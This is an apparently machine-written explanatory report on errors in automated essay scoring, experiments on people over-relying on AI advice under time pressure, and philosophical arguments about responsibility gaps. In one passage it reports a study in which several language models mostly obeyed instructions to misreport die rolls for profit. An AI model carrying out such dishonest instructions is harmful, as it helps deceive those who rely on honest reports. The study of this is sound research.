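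The reviewers suggest adding a random sample of 500 to 1,000 scripts. With 1,000, NZQA could estimate an agreement rate of about 80% to within 2.5 percentage points. This would add only 6% to the number of scripts that people mark.

They also suggest that NZQA could save time by having people mark fewer scripts near the pass mark, or by showing markers the model's score and asking them to review it. The first option seems safer because people would still mark without seeing the model's score. A marker who has seen the score may be drawn towards it, and NZQA would lose the independent marks it uses to test and retrain the model.

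### The zero that should have been a six

In Massachusetts, software gives the first score to every English essay on the state tests (MCAS) in grades 3 to 8, and people also score 10% of them as a check. In grade 10, the software and a person each score every essay once, according to the state education department's (DESE's) *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*.

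In mid-July 2025 a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some pupils' preliminary scores did not fit their essays. Two essays seemed to be off by one and two points. A third had received zero out of seven, and the district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, thought it deserved six. The district told the state, whose contractor, Cognia, investigated. A temporary technical fault had caused wrong scores for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, a Boston.com report. The state had resolved the problem by early August.

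The state sends districts preliminary results every year so that they can report mistakes, and this time a teacher found a fault that neither the contractor nor the state had noticed. But that depended on the teacher having the essays and comparing them with the scores.

### What a 10% check can detect

If people check a random 10% of essays and a fault affects *k* of them, the chance that the check includes at least one is

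1 − 0.9ᵏ

A random check of 10% of essays has a 10% chance of including a wrongly scored essay if there is only one, a 27% chance of including at least one if there are three, and a 90% chance if there are 22. With 1,400 wrong scores, the check would almost certainly include some, and would be expected to include about 140. Either the human scorers read many of these essays and nobody reported a problem, or the fault fell outside the check, for example because it happened afterwards.

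The 140 wrong scores among 75,000 checked essays would have been easy to miss. If people and software normally give the same score to 80% of essays, the fault would have lowered that rate by about 0.15 percentage points, which is no more than the ordinary random variation between samples of that size. To find the fault, someone would have had to look into each large disagreement, such as a zero from the software and a six from a person.

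A 10% check is much better at finding widespread faults. If the software had wrongly given 2% of essays a zero, the check would have included about 1,500 of them. But it corrects only the essays that people read, so the other 90% of the wrong scores remain unless somebody traces the fault and rescores those essays, as Cognia did.

Crocker-Roberge suggested that the 10% check might not be enough for such important scores. Doubling it would still leave 80% of essays with no human reader. It would probably be cheaper and more effective to have a person read every essay that scores zero but contains a reasonable amount of text. This rule would have caught the worst of the Lowell errors.

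### New Jersey's 25% and the Dallas appeals

In spring 2026, New Jersey introduced a new test that uses a scoring engine from the company Cambium, trained on human scores from practice tests that pupils took the previous autumn. The engine scores most of the writing in grades 3 to 10 and flags "unusual" or "borderline" answers for a person to score. Cambium expects people to score about 25% of answers, according to GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. That is more human marking than in the previous year, when software alone scored about 90% of essays. Around 2016, however, the state had introduced a system in which every essay got both a human and an automated score.

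Steve Beatty, the president of the state's largest teachers' union, opposes machine scoring but argues that, if it goes ahead, a person should reassess the writing of any pupil who fails. That would protect pupils from the most harmful errors, including wrongful zeros that the software does not flag as unusual. It would not catch scores that are too high, which might hide a pupil's need for help.

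Pupils can also depend on someone appealing for them. In 2024 the Dallas school district asked Texas to have people rescore 4,600 tests that software had scored, and about 44% received higher scores. The 44% is not the software's error rate, because Dallas presumably chose tests whose scores looked too low, and a second human marker might also have disagreed with the first. The district had to pay $50 for every test whose score did not rise, which would come to about $129,000 for the 2024 batch. Dallas limited its requests because of the fee, so a pupil's chance of a correction depended partly on what the district could afford.

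### Language models and 761 university essays

The software in these school tests was trained on scripts that people had marked for that purpose. A general-purpose language model can mark essays without such training, which makes it tempting for a lecturer with many to mark. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology essays from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities.

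The researchers tried 27 prompts per model on a fifth of the essays, then used each model's best prompt on the rest. They compared the models' marks with the official ones, including whether both fell in the same degree class. British universities award a First for marks of 70 or more, an upper second for 60 to 69, and lower classes below that. A weighted average of the three models' marks fell in the same class as the official mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

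The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* summarises this as "around half the time", which is the average of the three universities' match rates. But Manchester Metropolitan supplied most of the essays, and the match rate across all the essays tested was about 44%.

The models pulled marks towards the middle. On average, they marked essays 11.6 points too high if people had given them less than 50, and 11.9 points too low if people had given them a First. When two essays' human marks differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by only about three. On that pattern, the models would give about 64 to an essay that people had marked at 75, and about 56 to one marked at 45.

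A second human marker would also produce part of this gap. Some essays get 75 because they are excellent and others because the marker was generous, so a second marker will score them lower on average. If two markers' scores correlate at 0.6 and are equally spread out, an essay that the first marked 75 will get about 70 from the second. That is still a First, but the models' 64 is not. Corsi and colleagues had only one official mark per essay, so they could not measure this effect directly.

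Telling the models to use the full range of marks did not make any of them more accurate, and giving them the university's full marking criteria made Gemini worse. Combining the models did not solve the problem either, because all three erred in the same direction on 63% of essays. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 19%. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. A university that uses one model to check another may therefore confirm the first model's mistakes.

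The models also gave higher marks to essays with more complex sentences, although sentence complexity had no detectable effect on human marks. The difference could disadvantage students who write plainly, or whose first language is not English, for reasons unrelated to their grasp of psychology.

Other researchers have also found that machine marks shift towards the middle. Cardiff University describes an experiment in which two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 bioscience essays. The resulting paper, *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, reports that ChatGPT inflated the marks of weak essays and reduced those of strong ones.

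### Newer models on school exams

Newer models have done better on shorter work. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) used 32,534 mock GCSE answers, each marked independently by two examiners. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa for the best model in each subject.

| Subject | Best model | Model with examiners | Examiners with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
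| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with two examiners more closely than they agree with each other simply because its marks vary less at random. If the examiners' errors are independent and kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, a perfect marker would have a kappa of about √0.65, or 0.81, with each English examiner, and GPT-5.5 is fairly close to that.

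The English result is less certain than the others because it is based on only eight questions and 899 answers. All three researchers work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers. Choosing the best of many models after seeing the results also slightly inflates the result. The study used different tasks, mark schemes and models from the university study, so it cannot show that newer models would mark degree essays well.

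A November 2026 test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on handwritten university exams had more mixed results. Kappa was 0.98 for multiple-choice questions but between 0.65 and 0.74 for the four other types, according to *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026). It was below 0.40 for two individual questions.

### How much human markers disagree

Supporters of machine marking object that critics compare it with an ideal human marker who does not exist. Walland and Benton note in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (2026) that English exam boards commonly have one person mark each essay, a method its critics consider unreliable. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of psychology degrees in which the correlation between first and second markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. The correlation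 between their combined models' marks and the human marks was within that range at Cambridge (0.68) and barely within it at Nottingham (0.48), but below it at Manchester Metropolitan (0.39). *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that the models' errors were often no larger than the differences between human graders.

Some supporters also think that researchers should ask the models to compare scripts instead of marking them individually. No More Marking, an organisation that runs writing assessments for schools, found that language models made baffling errors when asked for a mark, but agreed closely with human judges when asked which of two scripts was better (No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*). Software can combine many such comparisons into a scale. The organisation has assessed more than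 200,000 pieces of writing this way and reports results very similar to those of human judges (No More Marking's *Updates from our AI assessment projects*). It is describing its own service, but the method is promising because a model that has to choose between two scripts cannot give every script a middling mark.

The supporters are right that nobody should expect a machine to match one person's marks perfectly. Human disagreement is also a good reason to use a machine as a second marker. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, the full report on the 761 essays, considers this among other uses. But re-marking every essay on which the models chose a different degree class would add to the markers' work, because it would mean re-marking 37% of essays at Cambridge and 65% at Manchester Metropolitan.

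Disagreement between human markers is a weaker argument for letting a machine mark alone. A degree usually includes essays marked by many people, so harsh and generous marking partly cancel out. If the same model marks every essay and scores the best ones too low, a strong student loses marks each time.

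## Experiments on people who check machine advice against the clock

Experimenters can test whether people overrule a machine when it is wrong by planting wrong advice, setting a time limit and counting how often people accept the wrong advice. Their results suggest that people in a hurry rely on a machine somewhat more, but it is less clear that they accept more of its mistakes.

### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

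Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, to estimate this share in 20 images. They first worked alone, then two weeks later estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

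The researchers measured how far each person had moved towards the AI:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

A reliance score of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. If someone first estimated 20%, the AI gave 40% and the person settled on 32%, their score was 12/(12 + 8), or 0.6.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The difference is statistically significant but small. Someone who started 20 points away from the AI's estimate would move about 11 points towards it with the countdown, instead of about 10.

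The measure is also flawed because it counts movement in any direction. If the person in the example had moved away from the AI's estimate, down to 10%, they would still have scored 0.25. People rarely give exactly the same estimate twice, so some of the apparent reliance is ordinary inconsistency, which may increase when people hurry. A second analysis, which treated the final estimate as a weighted mix of the first estimate and the AI's, is less affected by this problem. It also showed more reliance on the AI under the countdown, with the AI's weight rising from 0.41 to 0.48.

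Relying on the AI was mostly sensible, as it reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But an average can hide harmful changes. One type of genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 29 of 560 cases, people moved to the correct side after seeing correct advice. In 38 cases (7%), they abandoned a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so it's possible that some of them would have changed their minds anyway.

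The 7% rate was the same with and without the countdown. The researchers argue that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, because the average error rose from 19 points to 28. However, each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The finding that more experienced staff relied less on the AI is better supported.

### Trauma doctors who had already decided

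Emergency clinicians were harder to sway. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 clinicians from six US health systems 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. The clinicians had to decide whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They heard a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

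In three cases the clinicians had no help. In another three, a screen summarised the patient's information as it came in and highlighted anything abnormal. In the other six, the screen also showed a risk level and a recommendation at the end of the report. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no help (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone they were 1.26 times as high, which could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two kinds of help was not statistically significant either, so these results don't show that adding a recommendation works better than giving information alone.

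Part of the benefit may also be due to chance. The two kinds of screen were identical until the recommendation appeared, yet the final answers clinicians chose in that period were right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone. The 64% is a little high because it excludes answers that clinicians corrected after seeing a recommendation, but there were probably too few of these to explain the whole gap.

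The wrong recommendations caused few errors. Clinicians saw 71 of them while still working on a case, and gave a wrong final answer in 34 of those instances. In 26 of the 34, they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared, so the bad advice could have caused at most eight errors, or 11% of the 71. Clinicians more often failed to use good advice. Of the 203 correct recommendations they saw, they used 15 to correct a mistake, but in 51 cases they kept a wrong answer they had already chosen.

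Timing probably explains much of this. In about half of all decisions, the clinicians chose an answer before hearing any physical examination findings. In those cases, a recommendation that arrives at the end can only prompt them to reconsider. Showing it earlier would give it more influence, but the software would have less information to base it on.

### Luggage and faces

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people inspect luggage X-rays for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, while others had an automated aid that was either highly reliable or less reliable. The shorter limit led to worse decisions among people who worked alone and those who got the aid's advice before inspecting the X-ray, but not among those who got the advice afterward.

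In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The same thing happened when people matched faces. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment in which 129 members of the public saw pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and judged whether both showed the same person. After answering, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers had truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

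Participants were right 65% of the time before they saw the system's verdict and 79% afterwards. Had they always accepted the verdict, they would have been right 92% of the time. When they overruled the system, they corrected a few of its mistakes but added many more, so their final decisions contained more than two and a half times as many errors as the system's.

Participants changed their answers on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second ones, partly because their first answers were worse after a brief look at the faces, which left more for the system to correct. They were poor at telling good advice from bad, switching to the system's answer on 16% of the pairs it got right and 18% of those it got wrong.

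### Advice before or after a first answer

The order of advice and judgement mattered in the luggage study. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of order directly in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants recruited online chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens using a set of logical rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

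Some people saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change. Under time pressure, a clock counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle and turned red at zero, though people could keep working. The table gives the results of the first experiment, which had 159 participants. "Poor advice" means any recommendation other than the best medicine.

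| Help | Timer | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.58 | 63 | – |
| None | Yes | 0.59 | 41 | – |
| Advice first | No | 0.74 | 48 | 51% |
| Advice first | Yes | 0.72 | 39 | 56% |
| Own answer first | No | 0.75 | 65 | 37% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 0.75 | 56 | 42% |

The rise from 51% to 56% was not statistically significant. Everyone in this experiment worked both with and without the timer, and those who started with it stayed fast after it was gone. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with a timer or without one. This time, people who saw the advice first accepted significantly more poor advice when they had a timer. They were also faster than those who had to answer first, and about as accurate.

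In both experiments, people who accepted a lot of poor advice in the first half tended to do so in the second half. So a supervisor could in principle plant errors to find out which reviewers need a different arrangement.

### Higher stakes and longer thought

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people check AI advice more carefully when a mistake matters more. The 52 participants diagnosed a made-up bone disease in pictures of virtual creatures, with no countdown. One group could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The AI's advice was wrong for 12 of the 40 pictures.

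With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but was no more accurate, and it accepted more of the AI's mistakes. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the typical person in the low-stakes group kept the right answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% in the high-stakes group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

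Under high stakes, thinking longer seems to have made no difference to whether people resisted wrong advice. Johnson concludes that they deferred more to it the longer they thought, but the published estimates don't support that. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer to decide roughly tripled the odds of resisting wrong advice. For the high-stakes group, that figure is multiplied by 0.32, which gives almost exactly 1, meaning no effect. Time and motivation still did not protect people who had no reliable way to check the answer.

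### How much of the problem is the clock

Studies disagree about whether hurried people accept more machine mistakes partly because the experiments were small. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the face recognition system made only two errors at each time limit. After people saw the wrong verdict, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% with a two-second limit and by 31% with a ten-second limit. The difference was not significant, but with so few errors the study could have missed a real effect. The pathology study had the same weakness.

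Experiments in which more of the advice is wrong tend to find an effect of time pressure. Two examples are the second puzzle experiment and Tatasciore and Loft's experiment in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, where people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with an automated adviser's help. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in Tatasciore and Loft's experiment spotted fewer of the adviser's errors with 12 seconds per decision than with 25.

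Time pressure probably makes people accept more bad advice, at least when they see the advice before forming a view, but it accounts for only a small part of the problem. In the first puzzle experiment, people without a timer still accepted half of the poor advice they saw first, although some of them would have reached the same poor answer alone. If an employer doubled the time per case, reviewers might still miss most of the machine's errors.

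Laboratory tasks leave out much of what happens at work. A countdown on each image is easy to control, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many samples to examine. The pathologists in their study also lacked the patient's history and other views of the tissue. Online volunteers have no professional reputation to lose and no colleague to ask. Most sessions are too short to show how people behave after months with a system that is nearly always right, or with one that raises mostly false alarms, as hospital sepsis alerts do.

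The proportion of wrong advice also matters, because people who see an error every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than people who see one a month. The advice was wrong about 8% of the time in the face study, 25% for the trauma doctors and 40% in the puzzles (counting merely acceptable answers as wrong).

### Handing moral decisions to AI

People may also delegate because they don't want to decide themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied this in two experiments with 5,639 participants in total. Participants could choose between funding a mosquito net for one child and vitamin A supplements for seven, or they could leave the choice to a delegate, which was an AI for some and another participant for others. Those who delegated would never learn the result. The researchers carried out the donation for one participant in ten.

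In the first experiment, with 800 people, most of them students, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 7% when it was a person. In the second, with broader samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most people still decided for themselves, but the result contrasts with surveys in which people say they do not want machines to make moral decisions.

The second experiment also included a hypothetical version of the choice. Making the choice real raised delegation to the AI from 26% to 30%, but lowered delegation to a person from 21% to 16%. People who delegated felt less responsible, especially if they had delegated to an AI.

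Hüholt and Szech suggest that people convince themselves that the AI is capable so that they can hand over the burden of deciding. Participants who could delegate a real choice to an AI rated its abilities higher than those with a hypothetical choice, at 2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale. The difference is small, and people facing a real choice may instead have thought harder about what an AI could do. Participants knew nothing about how the AI worked, so they had little evidence for either rating.

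Time pressure may also weaken people's sense of responsibility. Salatino and colleagues had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack, with either 4 or 15 seconds per decision. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their own responsibility at an average of 75 without AI advice and 69 with it. Their average rating was also slightly lower with 4 seconds (71) than with 15 (73). The researchers had expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but they report that neither the time limit nor the AI affected how often participants attacked. The experiment is therefore evidence about how responsible people feel, not about over-reliance.

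### Vague goals and dishonest results

How people instruct a machine can also affect how honestly they behave. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Nobody else saw the die, so people could easily lie to earn more.

In the first study, of 597 people, about 95% of those who reported the die rolls themselves were honest. The others had a machine report for them. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each number, about 50% when they chose example data to train the machine, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same rates.

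The 15% figure depends on a strict definition that counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Some people may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' explanation that people find it easier to cheat when they don't have to spell out the lie. Setting a broad goal is also quicker than writing detailed rules, so it probably appeals to people in a hurry, although these experiments did not test time pressure.

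When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. About half of the human agents refused instructions to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by obeying, while GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly complied. Warnings usually reduced compliance without eliminating it, and an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task worked best. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may refuse more often, but an organisation that replaces a clerk with software may still lose someone who would have refused a dishonest order.

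### Approving an AI agent's requests

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they run a command, send a message or spend money. If several agents make 600 requests a day, spending 30 seconds on each would take five hours. If one request in a thousand is harmful, someone who approves everything at a glance will be right 99.9% of the time but will let through a harmful request roughly every other day.

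People would probably be less vigilant when approving agents' requests than they were in the experiments on advice, because the advice in those experiments was wrong far more often than one time in a thousand. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. A person who approves 95% of requests may be clicking without reading, or may be supervising agents that rarely ask for anything unreasonable. To tell the difference, an employer would have to plant harmful requests and count how many get rejected. Reducing the number of requests, for instance by letting agents take harmless, reversible steps without asking, would help more than telling people to concentrate.

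### Remedies and what they cost in time

The best-tested remedy is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the machine's. In the timed part of the first puzzle experiment, this cut the acceptance of poor advice from 56% to 42% but added 17 seconds to each puzzle. About 40% of the recommendations were poor, so over 100 puzzles people would accept five or six fewer poor recommendations and spend 28 more minutes, or about five minutes for each additional one rejected.

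Whether it is worthwhile to make people answer before seeing the advice depends on how many cases are waiting. At the speeds in the table, someone working with a timer for 20 minutes would score about 22 points seeing the advice first, 16 answering first, and 17 with no advice. With a long queue, answering first could therefore cancel the machine's whole benefit. It makes more sense when there are few cases or when accepting bad advice does serious harm, which the points do not measure.

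Mastrianni and colleagues note that forcing people to wait before they see a recommendation can make them less likely to accept it, whether it is right or wrong, and that users find these systems less useful. They also describe two studies of what people do with extra time. In Rastogi and colleagues' study, people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and more time helped them move away from wrong predictions. In Cao and colleagues' study, people answered first, and more time made them more willing to accept the AI's advice. In both, hurried people tended to stick with the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own. A delay is therefore most useful after people have seen all the evidence, when they can still change their minds.

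Showing how uncertain the machine is takes less time, but the evidence that it helps is weaker. The trauma doctors took no longer to decide with a screen that showed a risk level beside each recommendation than without one, but the experiment did not test the risk level separately. When the researchers interviewed nine emergency physicians about early designs, some found risk levels hard to interpret. One asked whether "medium risk" meant that the treatment was recommended or not.

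A system's uncertainty can also determine when it gives advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Noti and Chen, who improved people's predictions of reoffending by showing the AI's recommendation only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right. This adds no reading time, but the designers need good data on where people and the AI each make mistakes.

A person and a machine can also judge each case separately, with a formula combining their answers. Hua and colleagues cite research on face matching in which this produced better results than either achieved alone. The person still has to examine every case, so the method saves no labour, but nobody spends time deciding whether to trust the machine. The person also loses the final say, which is often the reason for having a human reviewer.

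## Who answers for a decision nobody had time to check

When a hurried decision goes wrong, "who is responsible?" can mean who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who must explain it, or who must pay. The answers often differ. Suppose a flat battery in a shopping centre's defibrillator helps cause a patient's death. The manager who skipped the monthly checks may be to blame, the company that runs the centre must explain what happened, and its insurer may have to pay.

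### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be blamed for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts or should have known them. When a decision happens too fast for people to intervene, they lack that control. Nobody at a bank can study an instant euro transfer within ten seconds, and an employee who learns of a decision only after it has taken effect cannot choose differently.

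The more decisions software makes, the harder it is for a manager to know which ones are wrong. If a lender's software makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, the lender's manager knows that about 1,000 are mistakes but not which ones.

Much depends on whether people can be blamed for a machine's errors when they knew only its error rate. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that this knowledge is not enough. Even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, a particular lift may still make errors, so Matthias thinks the figure does not help settle who is responsible. But people often blame one another on the basis of such knowledge. If a bus company knows that one in a hundred of its buses has bad brakes and sends them all out anyway, not knowing which one would crash is no excuse. The company is to blame because it knowingly took the risk, even though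 it did not choose the victims.

### Matthias's argument

A responsibility gap is a harm for which, it is argued, no person can fairly be held responsible because a machine made the choice. Matthias's argument for such gaps has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee how it will behave.
2. Some machines change their own rules by learning while they work.
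3. Neither the makers nor the operators of such a machine can predict or control everything it does.
4. For some of the harm it causes, therefore, there is nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting is expensive. The system learns by trial and error, so its makers cannot remove every error without stopping it from learning. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, and concludes that people must address the gap in responsibility in both morality and law.

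The second step does not apply to a defibrillator, Knight Capital's trading program or Ofqual's formula, because none of them learned while in use. People wrote or approved their rules and could have tested them beforehand. But Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine in real time, whether or not it learns, if it works too fast or handles too many variables, as with a computer that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building.

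### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, drew a stricter conclusion about weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Fighting a war justly, on this view, requires that somebody can fairly answer for the people it kills. Sparrow considers three candidates and rejects them all:

- The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices that they could not predict or control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
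- The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets.
- The machine is not responsible because nobody could punish it. Punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be wrong. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because air combat may soon move too fast for a person to decide, and weapons that wait for approval would then lose to those that don't. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer to tell friend from foe, much as a busy nurse may rely on a triage score.

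Sparrow accepts that a commander answers for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, such as an artillery shell that lands off target. His argument for a responsibility gap applies only when a machine chooses in some fuller sense, which he admits is hard to define. A credit score or a trading program that follows a fixed rule is much more like the shell.

### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

One reply is to hold people responsible for an earlier decision that they had time to think about. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but is still to blame for setting out drunk. Similarly, the people who deploy a fast machine usually had time to test it, limit what it could do and decide whether to use it. Schieman, who calls the responsibility gap "alleged", accepts that people who release lethal robots will, in an obvious sense, be responsible for what the robots do.

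This reply works well when the earlier decision was careless, as it was at Knight. It works less well when people tested the machine properly, published its error rates and had good reason to use it, but a rare mistake still killed someone. They partly caused the death but did nothing wrong.

Simpson and Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame in such cases and argue that this is tolerable. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) summarise their view in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse although everyone involved took reasonable precautions. A new technology is acceptable in the same way if it reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. The condition about each person matters because a sepsis alert could reduce deaths overall while missing most cases in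 young patients, as Epic's newer model did in Boston.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that Simpson and Müller take for granted what counts as reasonable care with AI, which is the question in dispute. They cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who doubts that the usual legal tests of intention and foresight fit systems that behave unexpectedly. This is a good objection for AI agents, whose users have few agreed standards to follow, but a weaker one for defibrillators, which have a numerical accuracy goal for each heart rhythm.

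### Holding organisations responsible, and denying the gap

An organisation can answer for harm that none of its employees could have prevented alone. It can hire more reviewers, take fewer cases, switch the software off, or combine what different employees know. Knight Capital itself paid the $12 million penalty for its failure. Critics object that fines fall on shareholders who took no part in the decision, and that companies and bureaucracies have "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote. An organisation can still explain itself, compensate victims and change its procedures.

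*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, arguing that Sparrow's case rests on an incoherent assumption and that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. One argument for this is that a machine either truly makes its own choices, in which case it can answer for them, or carries out choices that people made, in which case those people can.

Sparrow thinks there is something in between, and compares the machine to a child soldier. Child soldiers make real choices that their commanders do not fully control, but they are too young to be fully responsible for them. The comparison shows that the dilemma leaves out a possibility. It also counts against Sparrow's conclusion about commanders, because few people would excuse an officer who sent children into battle on the grounds that the children chose whom to shoot.

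### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is really at least four problems, and that Matthias described only the first.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who meets the conditions for blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
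| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government agency that relies on a private company's system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers who consider only the technical benefits of AI |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. An insurer might compensate a crash victim's family even though nobody can explain the crash, and a lender might fully explain why it refused a loan when nobody was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore warn against relying only on new liability laws or only on software that explains its decisions. They favour "meaningful human control", which means designing the whole system of people, machines and rules around human reasons and abilities. They present this more as a goal than as a test an organisation could pass or fail.

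For hurried decisions, active responsibility is the most useful of the four, because it applies while there is still time to act. A hospital has months to choose an alert threshold, even if its nurses have only minutes to respond to each alert.

### The problem of many hands

The culpability gap existed before machines made decisions. Political theorists had already described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. An automated car adds more contributors, because its behaviour may depend on the driver, the manufacturer, two software companies, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers.

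Suppose harm occurs only if four independent safeguards fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. All four will fail on average once in 10,000 times. When they do, the person responsible for each safeguard can truthfully say that any of the other three would have prevented the harm if it had worked.

In government, software has moved discretion from officials who met the public to programmers and data analysts who do not. Citizens whose records contain a mistake may not know whom to ask, especially if several agencies have copied the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible.

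Someone who could easily have prevented the harm is still at fault even if three others could have prevented it too, because blame is not a fixed amount that contributors divide among themselves.

### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over it sometimes takes too much of the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

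Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

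Less than two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish agrees that the operators made it worse, but objects that the focus on their mistakes drew attention away from other people's. The designers had left the operators without essential information, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters.

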